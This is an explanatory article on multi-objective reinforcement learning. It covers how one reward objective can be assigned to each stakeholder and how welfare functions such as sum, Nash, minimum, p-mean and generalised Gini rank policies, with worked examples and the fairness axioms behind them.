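# One objective per stakeholder: multi-objective reinforcement learning with welfare functions

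## Decision processes with a vector of rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards, one per objective, and raising one often lowers another. Each reward can measure a criterion, such as speed or cost, or one person's results. When the rewards represent people's results, a welfare function can rank the agent's possible behaviours by condensing everyone's results into a single number. Both cases use the same mathematical model, an extension of the Markov decision process.

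### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that makes one decision after another in a world that responds partly by chance. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, a doctoral dissertation on multi-objective agents, builds the model from six parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
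- a reward function R(s, a), the number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- an initial distribution μ(s), the probability that a run starts in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A planning algorithm is given the transition and reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually has neither and learns from the states and rewards it observes.

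For example, a machine can be in one of two states, sound or worn. While it is sound, the agent can run it fast or slow. A fast step yields 5 units of output, and with probability ½ it leaves the machine worn. A slow step yields 3 units and causes no wear. A worn machine allows only one action, repair, which yields nothing and makes the machine sound again for the next step. The machine starts sound. The discount factor γ is ½, far lower than in most applications, to keep the arithmetic short.

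A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1. "Always run fast when sound" is both stationary and deterministic. "When sound, toss a coin between fast and slow" is stationary but stochastic. "Run fast until the first repair, then slow for ever" is deterministic but depends on history.

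The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Under the always-fast policy, the return depends on luck. A machine that wears out at every opportunity produces 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a return of about 6.67. A machine that never wore out would have a return of 10, though the probability of avoiding wear shrinks to zero as the run goes on. The value of a policy π is its expected return, V(π) = E[G], the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

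There is no need to enumerate the runs in order to find it. The Bellman equation expresses the value of starting in a state through the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ( R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) )

For the always-fast policy this gives V(sound) = 5 + ½ · (½ V(sound) + ½ V(worn)) and V(worn) = ½ V(sound), so a sound machine is worth 8 and a worn one 4. Always running slow gives V(sound) = 3 + ½ V(sound), so a sound machine is worth 6 and the always-fast policy is better.

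Discounting rewards over an endless run is one convention. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) lists two others, the plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) and the long-run average reward per step. The fast machine is sound for two thirds of its steps and averages 3⅓ per step, against 3 for the slow one. The paper notes that the system's designer picks the criterion, which the process itself does not determine.

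*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) states the classical theorem that, for infinite runs with additive scalar rewards, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal. For the machine, it is therefore enough to compare two policies, and no use of memory or randomness can beat 8.

### From one reward to several

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP whose reward function returns a vector, with one entry for each objective. States, actions and transitions are defined as in an ordinary MDP.

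Suppose that the machine's owner also cares about cost. Running the machine costs 1 per step at either speed, and a repair costs 6. With cost entered as a negative number, so that more is better on both entries, the reward vectors are (5, −1) for a fast step, (3, −1) for a slow step and (0, −6) for a repair. The return vector of a run is the discounted sum of its reward vectors, entry by entry, and the value vector of a policy is the expected return vector:

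**V**(π) = E[**r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …]

The Bellman equation holds for each entry of the value vector separately. Always running fast has the value vector (8, −4), and always running slow has (6, −2). Individual returns can differ a good deal from the value vector. A machine that always runs fast has the return vector (6.67, −5.33) if it wears out at every opportunity and (10, −2) if it never wears out.

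In the field's earlier work, the objectives were criteria such as travel time and fuel cost, which Roijers and colleagues give as examples for an autonomous vehicle. Having each entry of the reward vector represent a person is a later modelling choice. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia do this in *Policy Aggregation* (2024), where each individual has a separate reward function.

### Why the vectors do not name a best policy

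Unlike two numbers, two vectors may have no ranking. The fast policy has more output, 8 against 6, but the slow policy has the better cost entry, −2 against −4. The MOMDP does not specify whether two units of output are worth two units of cost.

Some comparisons do survive. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. Röpke illustrates this with four settings of a traffic signal, scored on delay (in minutes per vehicle, entered as a negative number) and on safety from 0 to 10:

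| Setting | Delay | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 9 |
| B | −8 | 7 |
| C | −12 | 7 |
| D | −9 | 7.5 |

B dominates C, since it is equally safe and quicker. A, B and D are mutually incomparable, and these undominated vectors make up the Pareto front. Dominance gives only a partial order, so it can rule out bad policies but usually leaves several to choose from.

The theorem about deterministic stationary policies also fails once there are several objectives. Roijers and colleagues show this with an example adapted from D. J. White's 1982 work. The example has a single state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action gives (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), and none of the three dominates another. But a policy that alternates between the first two actions has a value vector of roughly (15.8, 14.2), which is higher than (10, 10)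 on both entries. This policy is deterministic but not stationary, because the action depends on whether the step is odd or even. Tossing a coin at the start to choose one of the first two actions, then taking that action forever, gives (15, 15) on average and also dominates (10, 10). So, unlike in the scalar case, the kinds of policy that a designer permits affect which outcomes count as efficient.

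### Fixing a function, or learning a set

Choosing a best policy requires information about how the objectives trade off. The designer can supply it before learning starts by fixing a function that turns the value vector into one number. Any two policies can then be compared, and the agent needs to learn only one. The multi-objective literature calls this function a utility function or scalarisation function. A welfare function is the equivalent when the vector's entries belong to people.

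The simplest choice is a weighted sum. If output has weight w and cost has weight 1 − w, the fast policy scores 12w − 4 and the slow policy 8w − 2, so fast is better exactly when w exceeds ½. Weighting the total rewards gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up, so the designer can replace every reward vector with its weighted sum and use any standard algorithm. Non-linear functions generally lack this property, and the Bellman equation, which relies on rewards that add up over time, no longer applies directly.

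Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues grant that converting a problem with vector rewards into one with scalar rewards may be possible in principle, but they point out that it takes two steps. Someone must specify the scalarisation function, then construct an MDP with additive scalar rewards that matches it. Either step can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. The function may depend on facts that are not yet available, and the matching MDP may need so many extra states that nobody can solve it.

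Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, also object that tuning a scalar reward by hand leaves the engineer to decide on behalf of the people in charge, such as a government in the case of a water reservoir. The engineer adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable, guessing at both those people's preferences and the effect of each weight on the outcome. That effect is also hard to guess, since doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. The objection is fair against careless tuning, but it has less force where the weights are public and well founded, as with goods that trade at market prices.

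The alternative is to learn a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every function in some class, and choose from it later. For the machine and the class of weighted sums, the two policies "always fast" and "always slow" are enough for any w. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution, where pollution credits trade at a fluctuating price. The planner computes the set once and looks up the right policy when the day's price is known. They also consider cases in which the weights are never specified, such as a committee whose members have different agendas. The members then inspect the policies and pick one, which is often easier than agreeing on abstract weights.

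The required size of the set depends on the class of functions. A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum, while a Pareto coverage set contains one for every function that never falls when an entry rises. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines a Pareto coverage set as a set of policies whose value vectors together make up the Pareto front. In the traffic signal example, setting D is on the Pareto front of the four settings, but no weighted sum selects it, because an even mixture of A and B averages (−9, 8), which has the same delay as D and more safety.

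If the designer permits random choices, mixing policies from a convex coverage set can reproduce every vector on the Pareto front, so this smaller set suffices even for non-linear functions of the value vector. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing at random may be inappropriate in some cases, such as the treatment of patients. A designer who rules out chance for such reasons needs the larger Pareto coverage set, including non-stationary policies.

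### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward objects to optimise over, because a change in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. The occupancy measure of a policy gets around this. It records how much of its time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. To get the value of objective i, one would ordinarily go through the run step by step, multiplying the probability of each state and action by its reward and its discount. Collecting the terms by state and action instead puts every occurrence of R_i(s, a) together, and what multiplies it is d(s, a) divided by 1 − γ. Hence

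V_i(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) · R_i(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The rewards are constants, so each objective's value is a linear function of the occupancy measure, which is the same for all objectives. Alamdari and colleagues include the factor 1 − γ in their definition of value, so each value is the dot product of occupancy and reward.

For the machine, 1/(1 − γ) is 2 and there are three entries to track:

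| | Sound, fast | Sound, slow | Worn, repair | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | (8, −4) |
| Always slow | 0 | 1 | 0 | (6, −2) |
| Average of the two rows | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (7, −3) |

The output of the fast policy, for example, is 2 · (0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 0) = 8. Averaging the occupancy measures averages the value vectors exactly, but averaging the action probabilities does not. A policy that chooses fast or slow with equal probability whenever the machine is sound has the value vector (7.11, −3.11). Dividing each entry of an occupancy measure by the total for its state recovers a policy. In the last row, this gives a probability of 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 of running fast whenever the machine is sound. In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action.

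A list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure if it balances the flow through every state:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) d(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is what arrives there, from the start of the run and from earlier steps. For the worn state the condition says that the repair entry must be a quarter of the fast entry, as it is in every row of the table. With a fixed horizon the measure needs a separate entry for each time step, and *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the matching result: each such measure corresponds to a randomised policy that may change from step to step.

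These conditions are all linear, so the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. A linear map turns a polytope into a polytope, so the achievable value vectors form one too. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to policies that must respect safety limits, since each limit adds a linear inequality. For discounted processes that can start in any state, Li, Ju and Shroff show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) that deterministic policies achieve all the corners of the set of value vectors. The machine's set is the line segment from (8, −4) to (6, −2). Every point on it is Pareto optimal, so the Pareto front contains infinitely many vectors, all of which can be achieved by mixing the two deterministic policies at its ends.

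## Giving each stakeholder one objective

Output and cost matter to the same person, the machine's owner. The entries of the reward vector can also belong to different people or groups, called stakeholders. The agent's decisions affect the stakeholders, and each has a reward function, but they take no actions in the model.

### The construction

The construction takes four steps:

1. List the stakeholders, sh₁ to shₙ.
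2. For each stakeholder i, write a scalar reward function R_i(s, a), the amount that stakeholder i gains when the agent takes action a in state s.
3. Stack the n functions into one vector, **R**(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₙ(s, a)). The number of objectives d then equals the number of stakeholders n.
4. Choose a welfare function W and rank policies by W(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)).

Stakeholder i's utility is entry i of the value vector or, for a single run, entry i of the return vector.

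Suppose that a repair crew serves three districts. The state records where the crew is and which faults are open, and at each step the crew either drives to another district or repairs a fault where it is. Each completed repair gives a reward of 1 to the district where it takes place and 0 to the other two. A run lasts one month, without discounting, so each entry of a value vector is the expected number of repairs in one district per month. The choice is between three policies:

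| Policy | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| π₂ | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| π₃ | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Under π₁ the crew mostly stays in district 1, where the jobs are close together. The other two policies involve more driving, so total repairs fall from 30 under π₁ to 26 under π₂ and 23 under π₃.

None of the policies dominates another. Moving from π₁ to π₂ takes twelve repairs from district 1 and gives the other districts four each. Moving from π₂ to π₃ takes four more from district 1, gives district 3 one more and doesn't change the number in district 2. The welfare function determines whether these exchanges are worthwhile. If W adds up the entries, π₁ is best, and if W returns the smallest entry, π₃ is best.

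The list of stakeholders can also change which policy is best. Suppose the designer splits district 1 into two halves that each get half of its repairs. The value vectors become (12, 12, 4, 2), (6, 6, 8, 6) and (4, 4, 8, 7). Their smallest entries are 2, 6 and 4, so π₂ is now the best policy by that measure, although the crew does the same work. To remove this effect, the designer would have to count repairs per household.

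The construction also gives every stakeholder the same discount factor. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption for an AI agent acting for several principals, each with their own rewards and discount factor. Its welfare function is the sum of their discounted payoffs. If one principal has a discount factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, a reward of 1 counts equally for both at the start, but five steps later it counts about 0.03 for the impatient principal and 0.59 for the patient one. An agent that maximises the sum therefore has a reason to serve the impatient principal early. The paper notes that principals who share a discount factor can be treated as one when welfare is a sum. The repair crew would then receive a single reward of 1 for every repair, regardless of district.

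### From juries to objectives

This construction follows a definition that researchers proposed for language models. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, ask how to test whether a model serves people with different values. One of their answers is a jury {j₁, …, jₙ} that stands for some population. Each juror is a function that assigns a number to a response y to a query x, and a welfare function combines the numbers:

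w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))

Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark jury-pluralistic if it explicitly measures each juror in order to maximise the welfare function w. The jury might be a representative sample of a country, or it might deliberately favour certain people, as when an online community gives extra seats to users who face harassment. A juror's function can be a reward model trained on that person's ratings. Estimating it precisely may take a lot of data. They suggest reducing the amount needed by grouping people by characteristics such as nationality, though this ignores differences within each group.

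Sorensen and colleagues remark that once the jury and w are fixed, the remaining problem is ordinary reward maximisation. This is true of a single response, because w gives each response one number, but not of a sequence of actions. The repair crew completes at most one repair per step, so at least two entries of every step's reward vector are 0. If W returns the smallest entry and the designer applies it at every step, all three policies score 0. If the designer applies W to the monthly totals instead, it distinguishes between them. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule that a non-linear function must take the accumulated returns as its input, not the reward of each step.

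Vamplew and colleagues translate jury-pluralism into an MOMDP by assigning one objective to each stakeholder, so that d = n, and applying a utility function that trades the stakeholders off against each other. Their stakeholders include the system's users and any other people or groups whom its decisions affect. They give two conditions for taking everyone into account:

- The objectives and their rewards include every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant.
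- The choice of policy reflects the interests of all stakeholders.

Giving a stakeholder its own objective does not guarantee either condition. Suppose people in district 3 care about waiting times as well as the number of repairs. If R₃ counts only repairs, no welfare function can make up for the omission, because waiting times never enter the value vector. Even if R₃ is complete, W can give district 3 a weight of zero.

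A designer can try to write a function in advance that represents all parties. Vamplew and colleagues expect this to be very difficult in practice and warn that the function may represent the population's average preferences and neglect minority views. Alternatively, the stakeholders can choose from a Pareto coverage set by consultation or vote. This takes time and is subject to the well-studied limitations of voting systems.

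*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the term "jury pluralism" poorly chosen, since many people supply the input but the output may not represent the plurality of their opinions. The criticism also applies to the MOMDP version, because the crew follows one policy however many districts there are. If that policy is π₂, district 1 would have preferred π₁ and district 3 would have preferred π₃. A welfare function can take such a disagreement into account, but the chosen policy doesn't show that the districts disagreed.

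### What the rewards measure in practice

In published work, the entries of the reward vector represent anything from individual customers to things that are not people. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) begin *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* with a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects places that are hard to reach. To fix this, they treat the customers as users and give each one a reward for their own deliveries. This is close to the ideal case because each entry belongs to someone who wants it to be high.

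Fan and colleagues run their experiments on a simulated taxi that carries one passenger at a time. Each entry of the reward vector corresponds to one route, defined by its origin and destination, and increases when the taxi drops off a passenger who took that route. The supply of passengers is unlimited, so each "user" is a stream of different people. A high entry means that the taxi serves the route well, but it doesn't measure how the rides are distributed among the people waiting there.

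*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reuses the taxi with four routes and adds two cases. In one, a simulated natural disaster, the stakeholders are 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, distinguished by household income (three levels), distance from critical infrastructure (two) and population density (two). A cluster's reward is the average of a fraction for unmet need and the cluster's share of all the aid. The reward is therefore partly relative, because a rise in one cluster's share lowers the combined share of the other eleven.

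The other case uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian NGO that sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can call only a limited number of women each week, and the policy decides whom they call. Each reward function gives priority to a different social or demographic group, such as older or low-income beneficiaries. Here R_i represents a view about who should come first. The groups can overlap, so a woman who is both older and poor counts towards two entries, and a woman in neither group may count towards none.

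Sometimes the "stakeholder" is a criterion. In a second experiment by Fan and colleagues, the agent walks around a grid collecting gold, gems and swords, and each resource has its own entry. The problem is mathematically the same as the taxi problem, with the same algorithm and welfare function, but the reason for wanting balance is different. People waiting on a route that the taxi ignores can complain of unfair treatment, whereas ignoring swords is unfair to nobody, though the owner of the collection may still prefer a mixture. Fairness can therefore be a reason to choose a particular welfare function for the taxi, but not for the collecting agent.

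The two readings often appear together. Kim and colleagues let stakeholders be demographic groups, the stakeholders of a company, or "simply just abstract differences in values or preferences". *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a welfare function as one that aggregates the utilities of "all users (or objectives)". A reader can usually tell which reading applies by asking who, if anyone, would be worse off if the entry stayed low.

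### Stakeholders who act for themselves

In an MOMDP with one reward function per stakeholder, a single agent chooses every action and the stakeholders only receive the consequences. Such a model can easily be mistaken for a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, because both have one reward function per party. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, define a Markov game by a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each of at least two agents, and transition probabilities that depend on the agents' joint actions.

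A single agent can reach a different outcome from several self-interested agents, even when the rewards are identical. Suppose two districts each have their own crew. Each crew can work either in its own district, which gives that district 3, or on a shared water main, which gives each district 2. If both crews work on the main, each district gets 4, and if both stay home, each gets 3. If only one works on the main, its district gets 2 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other crew does, a district gains 1 by keeping its own crew home, so two self-interested districts end up with (3, 3). A single agent that dispatches both crews can achieve (4, 4), which Pareto-dominates (3, 3).

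*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of assumptions. Single-agent multi-objective reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is stationary and does not act strategically. This assumption fails when several agents interact, because the trade-offs available to each agent depend on the others' policies.

Rădulescu and colleagues classify settings with several agents by rewards and by utility. With team rewards, all agents receive the same vector, and with individual rewards their vectors differ. The utility can be a team utility, when all agents serve one interest, or individual, when each pursues its own. Under the heading of social choice, the aim is to maximise social welfare across the agents' individual utilities. Each combination calls for a different kind of solution:

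| | Team utility | Social choice | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Coverage sets | Mechanism design | Coverage sets with negotiation, or equilibria |
| **Individual reward** | Excluded as unrealistic | Mechanism design | Equilibria, or coverage sets as best responses |

An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, such as both crews staying at home. Mechanism design adds payments meant to ensure that agents gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

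Giving each stakeholder one objective falls under team reward and team utility, where W is the team's utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues note that such a problem reduces to one with a single agent that chooses everybody's actions. The reduction requires central control, as Garrido-Merchán emphasises in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) for games in which all agents receive the same payoff. Suppose that districts 2 and 3 each need one crew, and it does not matter which crew goes where. A dispatcher picks one of the two assignments. Crews that learn independently may both drive to district 2, because each can know the best achievable value without knowing which optimal assignment the other will follow.

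Rădulescu and colleagues also describe a similar construction in which the parties themselves act. Each agent has one objective, all agents receive the whole reward vector, and each agent's utility is its own entry. Unlike in a game with separate scalar rewards, the agents can take each other's results into account. For example, they can agree to rule out Pareto-dominated policies, or any policy when another has at least as high a total and a fairer distribution.

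Stakeholders who take no actions in the environment can still influence the result if the designer asks them for their rewards. When W favours the worst-off, a district benefits from understating how well the crew serves it. An MOMDP takes the reward functions as given, so it doesn't model this manipulation. Mechanism design does, but Rădulescu and colleagues point out that it typically requires optimal or nearly optimal policies and participants who can state their preferences exactly. The designer can avoid the problem by measuring reward as the number of completed repairs, provided someone other than the districts counts them.

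### Values as objectives

The main alternative is to let the objectives represent values, such as cost or safety, that different people weigh differently. Each stakeholder then has a personal utility function u_i over the whole vector **v** of results, and the welfare function combines the personal utilities:

W(u₁(**v**), …, uₙ(**v**))

Vamplew and colleagues call this fully pluralistic alignment, because it represents a diversity of both values and people. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of friends choosing a holiday. The friends all care about the cost, the distance to the beach, the hours of sun and the number of museums and other sights nearby. They all get the same holiday, and so the same vector, but one friend would give up a lot of sun for an extra museum and another would not.

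The number of objectives no longer depends on the number of people. A thousand friends would still need only four objectives, along with a thousand utility functions. Most algorithms for multi-objective reinforcement learning work efficiently only with a few objectives, so this can be a considerable advantage.

In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no existing agent of this kind. They saw the PRISM dataset as a step towards one, because its participants rated language models' answers on attributes such as factuality and safety and reported how important each attribute was to them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements part of the design with an algorithm that learns one reward vector for a whole society and separate weights for each cluster of its members. The evaluation uses simulated societies in two synthetic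 environments where the true rewards and weights are known. The algorithm produces a policy for each cluster, so a system that must make one decision for everybody would still need a welfare function over the clusters.

If every u_i is a weighted sum, the two designs are equivalent. Let w_ik be the weight stakeholder i gives to value k, and r_k the reward for that value. The designer can apply the weights at every step, as with the machine's output and cost, so that each stakeholder again has one objective, with reward R_i = Σₖ w_ik r_k. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this with a jury. It learns a small set of basic reward functions, and a set of weights for each person, from many people's comparisons between outcomes. The weighted mixtures are the reward functions of potential jurors. Because the basic functions are shared, each person's comparisons also help to estimate everyone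 else's rewards.

### A preference that no reward per step can express

The equivalence does not hold when a stakeholder's utility is not a weighted sum. For example, a stakeholder might care about the lesser of their total income and their total health, because money is of little use to them when they are ill and they still need money when they are well. The agent chooses twice on their behalf between work, which adds 1 to income, and rest, which adds 1 to health. The state does not record earlier choices.

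| Choices | Total income | Total health | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest, rest | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Work, rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest, work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that some scalar reward, added up over the two steps, expressed this preference. Let a_W and a_R be the rewards for work and rest at step one, and b_W and b_R the rewards at step two, with any discounting included. The four runs then score

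- a_W + b_W for working twice;
- a_R + b_R for resting twice;
- a_W + b_R for work and then rest;
- a_R + b_W for rest and then work.

The scores for working twice and resting twice add up to a_W + a_R + b_W + b_R, and so do the scores for the two mixed runs. The mixed runs therefore cannot both score higher than both of the others, so no choice of the four numbers gives the right ranking, let alone the right utilities. Taking the lesser of income and health at each step also fails, because one of them is always 0.

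A scalar reward becomes possible if the state records the totals so far. The designer can then give a reward of 1 each time the smaller total rises. But this makes the state space larger. With 100 choices instead of two, the agent could face 5,050 different combinations of income and health when making a decision, compared with a single state in the original problem.

With values as objectives, the reward vector is (income, health), and the stakeholder's utility function is u₁(**v**) = min(v₁, v₂), applied to the totals. The agent must still track income and health to make good choices, but nobody has to design a reward for their combination. Adding other people doesn't require changing the rewards. Suppose a family member cares only about income, so u₂(**v**) = v₁. Working twice gives utilities (0, 2), while one step of each gives (1, 1). A welfare function that returns the smallest utility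 prefers (1, 1), and one that adds the utilities is indifferent.

### Choosing between the designs

One objective per stakeholder is the simpler choice when a single quantity that adds up over time captures what each party wants, as with repairs, deliveries or rides. It also suits cases in which people can judge outcomes but cannot explain their judgments, because a reward model can learn from their ratings without anyone having to list the values behind them. If such a list omits something that matters to a stakeholder, that person's u_i cannot depend on it. The utility functions may also be hard to obtain. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient, who would struggle to say in advance exactly what chance of recovery would make up for each side effect.

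Values work better as objectives when many people care about the same few things, or when their preferences are non-linear or likely to change. If a stakeholder changes their mind, only u_i changes. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with a coverage set for the values can then switch to another policy without further training. With one objective per stakeholder, the trade-off is part of R_i, so the designer has to rewrite the reward and retrain the agent.

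The saving in objectives depends on everyone sharing the same results. Friends on holiday have the same weather, but health in district 1 and health in district 3 are different quantities. If the repair crew affected income and health in each of the three districts, the reward vector would need six entries, twice as many as there are stakeholders. When each district wants only as many repairs as possible, three entries are enough.

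## Welfare functions and the axioms behind them

The designer applies a welfare function W to the stakeholder utilities **u** = (u₁, …, uₙ), and the choice of W determines which of the repair crew's value vectors is best: (24, 4, 2), (12, 8, 6) or (8, 8, 7). Economists usually argue for a particular W by stating requirements, called axioms, and working out which functions meet them.

### The formulas

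The utilitarian sum is W(**u**) = u₁ + … + uₙ. Dividing it by n gives the average, which ranks policies in the same order. The egalitarian minimum, W(**u**) = min(u₁, …, uₙ), is the utility of the worst-off stakeholder.

Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ. Many papers instead use its nth root (the geometric mean) or the sum of the logarithms of the utilities (called proportional fairness). All three give the same ranking when utilities are positive.

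The p-mean is a family that contains the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Kim and colleagues define it for positive utilities and for p from −∞ to 1. When p is neither 0 nor −∞, the formula is

W_p(**u**) = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1, the p-mean is the average. The formula is undefined at p = 0 and p = −∞, so the p-mean is defined there by its limits, the geometric mean and the minimum respectively. For a given vector, the p-mean never falls as p rises. Policy π₁, for example, scores 2 at p = −∞, 3.79 at p = −1, 5.77 at p = 0 and 10 at p = 1. Fan and colleagues print the factor 1/n outside the outer bracket, which does not affect the ranking for any single p but means that scores for different values of p can't be compared. If each of three districts gets 8 repairs, the formula above gives 8 for every p, whereas theirs gives 8 at p = 1 and 24 at p = ½.

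Generalised Gini welfare first sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and then takes a weighted sum:

G(**u**) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

The weights add up to 1 and apply by rank, so the largest weight goes to whichever stakeholder is worst off. Weights of (1, 0, …, 0) give the minimum, and equal weights give the average. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the family also contains the welfare function that comes from the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. For three stakeholders, its weights are (5/9, 3/9, 1/9), and its value is the average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini index.

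The functions disagree about the repair crew:

| Welfare function | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 26 | 23 | π₁ |
| Product (Nash) | 192 | 576 | 448 | π₂ |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 7 | π₃ |
| Gini, weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 6.33 | 7.67 | 7.50 | π₂ |
| Gini, weights (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) | 5.11 | 7.33 | 7.44 | π₃ |
| Gini, weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 4.60 | 7.00 | 7.30 | π₃ |

Moving from π₂ to π₃ takes four repairs from district 1, the best-off, and gives one to district 3, the worst-off. With the weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), the gain counts for 1/2 and the loss for 4 · 1/6 = 2/3, so the move lowers welfare. With (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gain counts for 0.7 and the loss for 0.4, so the move raises welfare. The move lowers the product because district 3 gains a sixth and district 1 loses a third, which multiplies the product by 7/6 · 2/3 = 7/9.

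Under p-mean welfare, π₁ is best when p is above about 0.69, π₃ is best when p is below about −2.4, and π₂ is best in between.

### Monotonicity, symmetry and transfers

Three axioms recur throughout the literature on fair reinforcement learning.

- Monotonicity: welfare respects Pareto dominance. If **u** dominates **v**, then W(**u**) > W(**v**).
- Symmetry, also called anonymity or impartiality: it does not matter who has which utility. If **v** contains the same numbers as **u** in a different order, then W(**v**) = W(**u**).
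- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving utility from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one raises welfare. If uᵢ < uⱼ and 0 < ε < uⱼ − uᵢ, then adding ε to uᵢ and subtracting it from uⱼ raises W.

The range for ε allows transfers that make the poorer stakeholder the richer one. This is harmless under symmetry. For example, moving 3 from the second entry of (0, 4) to the first gives (3, 1), which is as good as (1, 3), the result of moving only 1.

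*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires a fair solution to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity, which correspond to these axioms. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same three properties to justify generalised Gini welfare. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a definition of fairness needs efficiency because, without it, giving every user nothing would be as good as giving every user 100.

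Minimising a measure of pure inequality can lead to a decision that is worse for everyone. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people, in which one decision imposes costs of 1 and 2 and the other imposes a cost of 3 on each person. The Gini index is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second, so a designer who minimised it would choose the second, even though both people bear higher costs. Generalised Gini welfare avoids this because it also depends on the level of the utilities.

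The sum satisfies monotonicity and symmetry but fails the transfer principle, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. It ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4), an example that Fan and colleagues use against it. The minimum fails strict monotonicity, because raising district 1's repairs under π₂ from 12 to 20 would leave the minimum at 6. It can also stay the same after a transfer between two districts that are not the worst-off.

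For positive utilities, Nash welfare and all other p-means with p below 1, except the minimum, meet all three axioms. So does generalised Gini welfare when every weight is positive and each is smaller than the one before.

The three axioms settle less than one might hope. A pure transfer keeps the total constant, but every move between the crew's policies changes the number of repairs, and the transfer principle does not specify how large a loss is acceptable. One can see how much the axioms leave open by adding up repairs from the worst-off district upwards:

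| | Worst-off district | Two worst-off | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| π₂ | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| π₃ | 7 | 15 | 23 |

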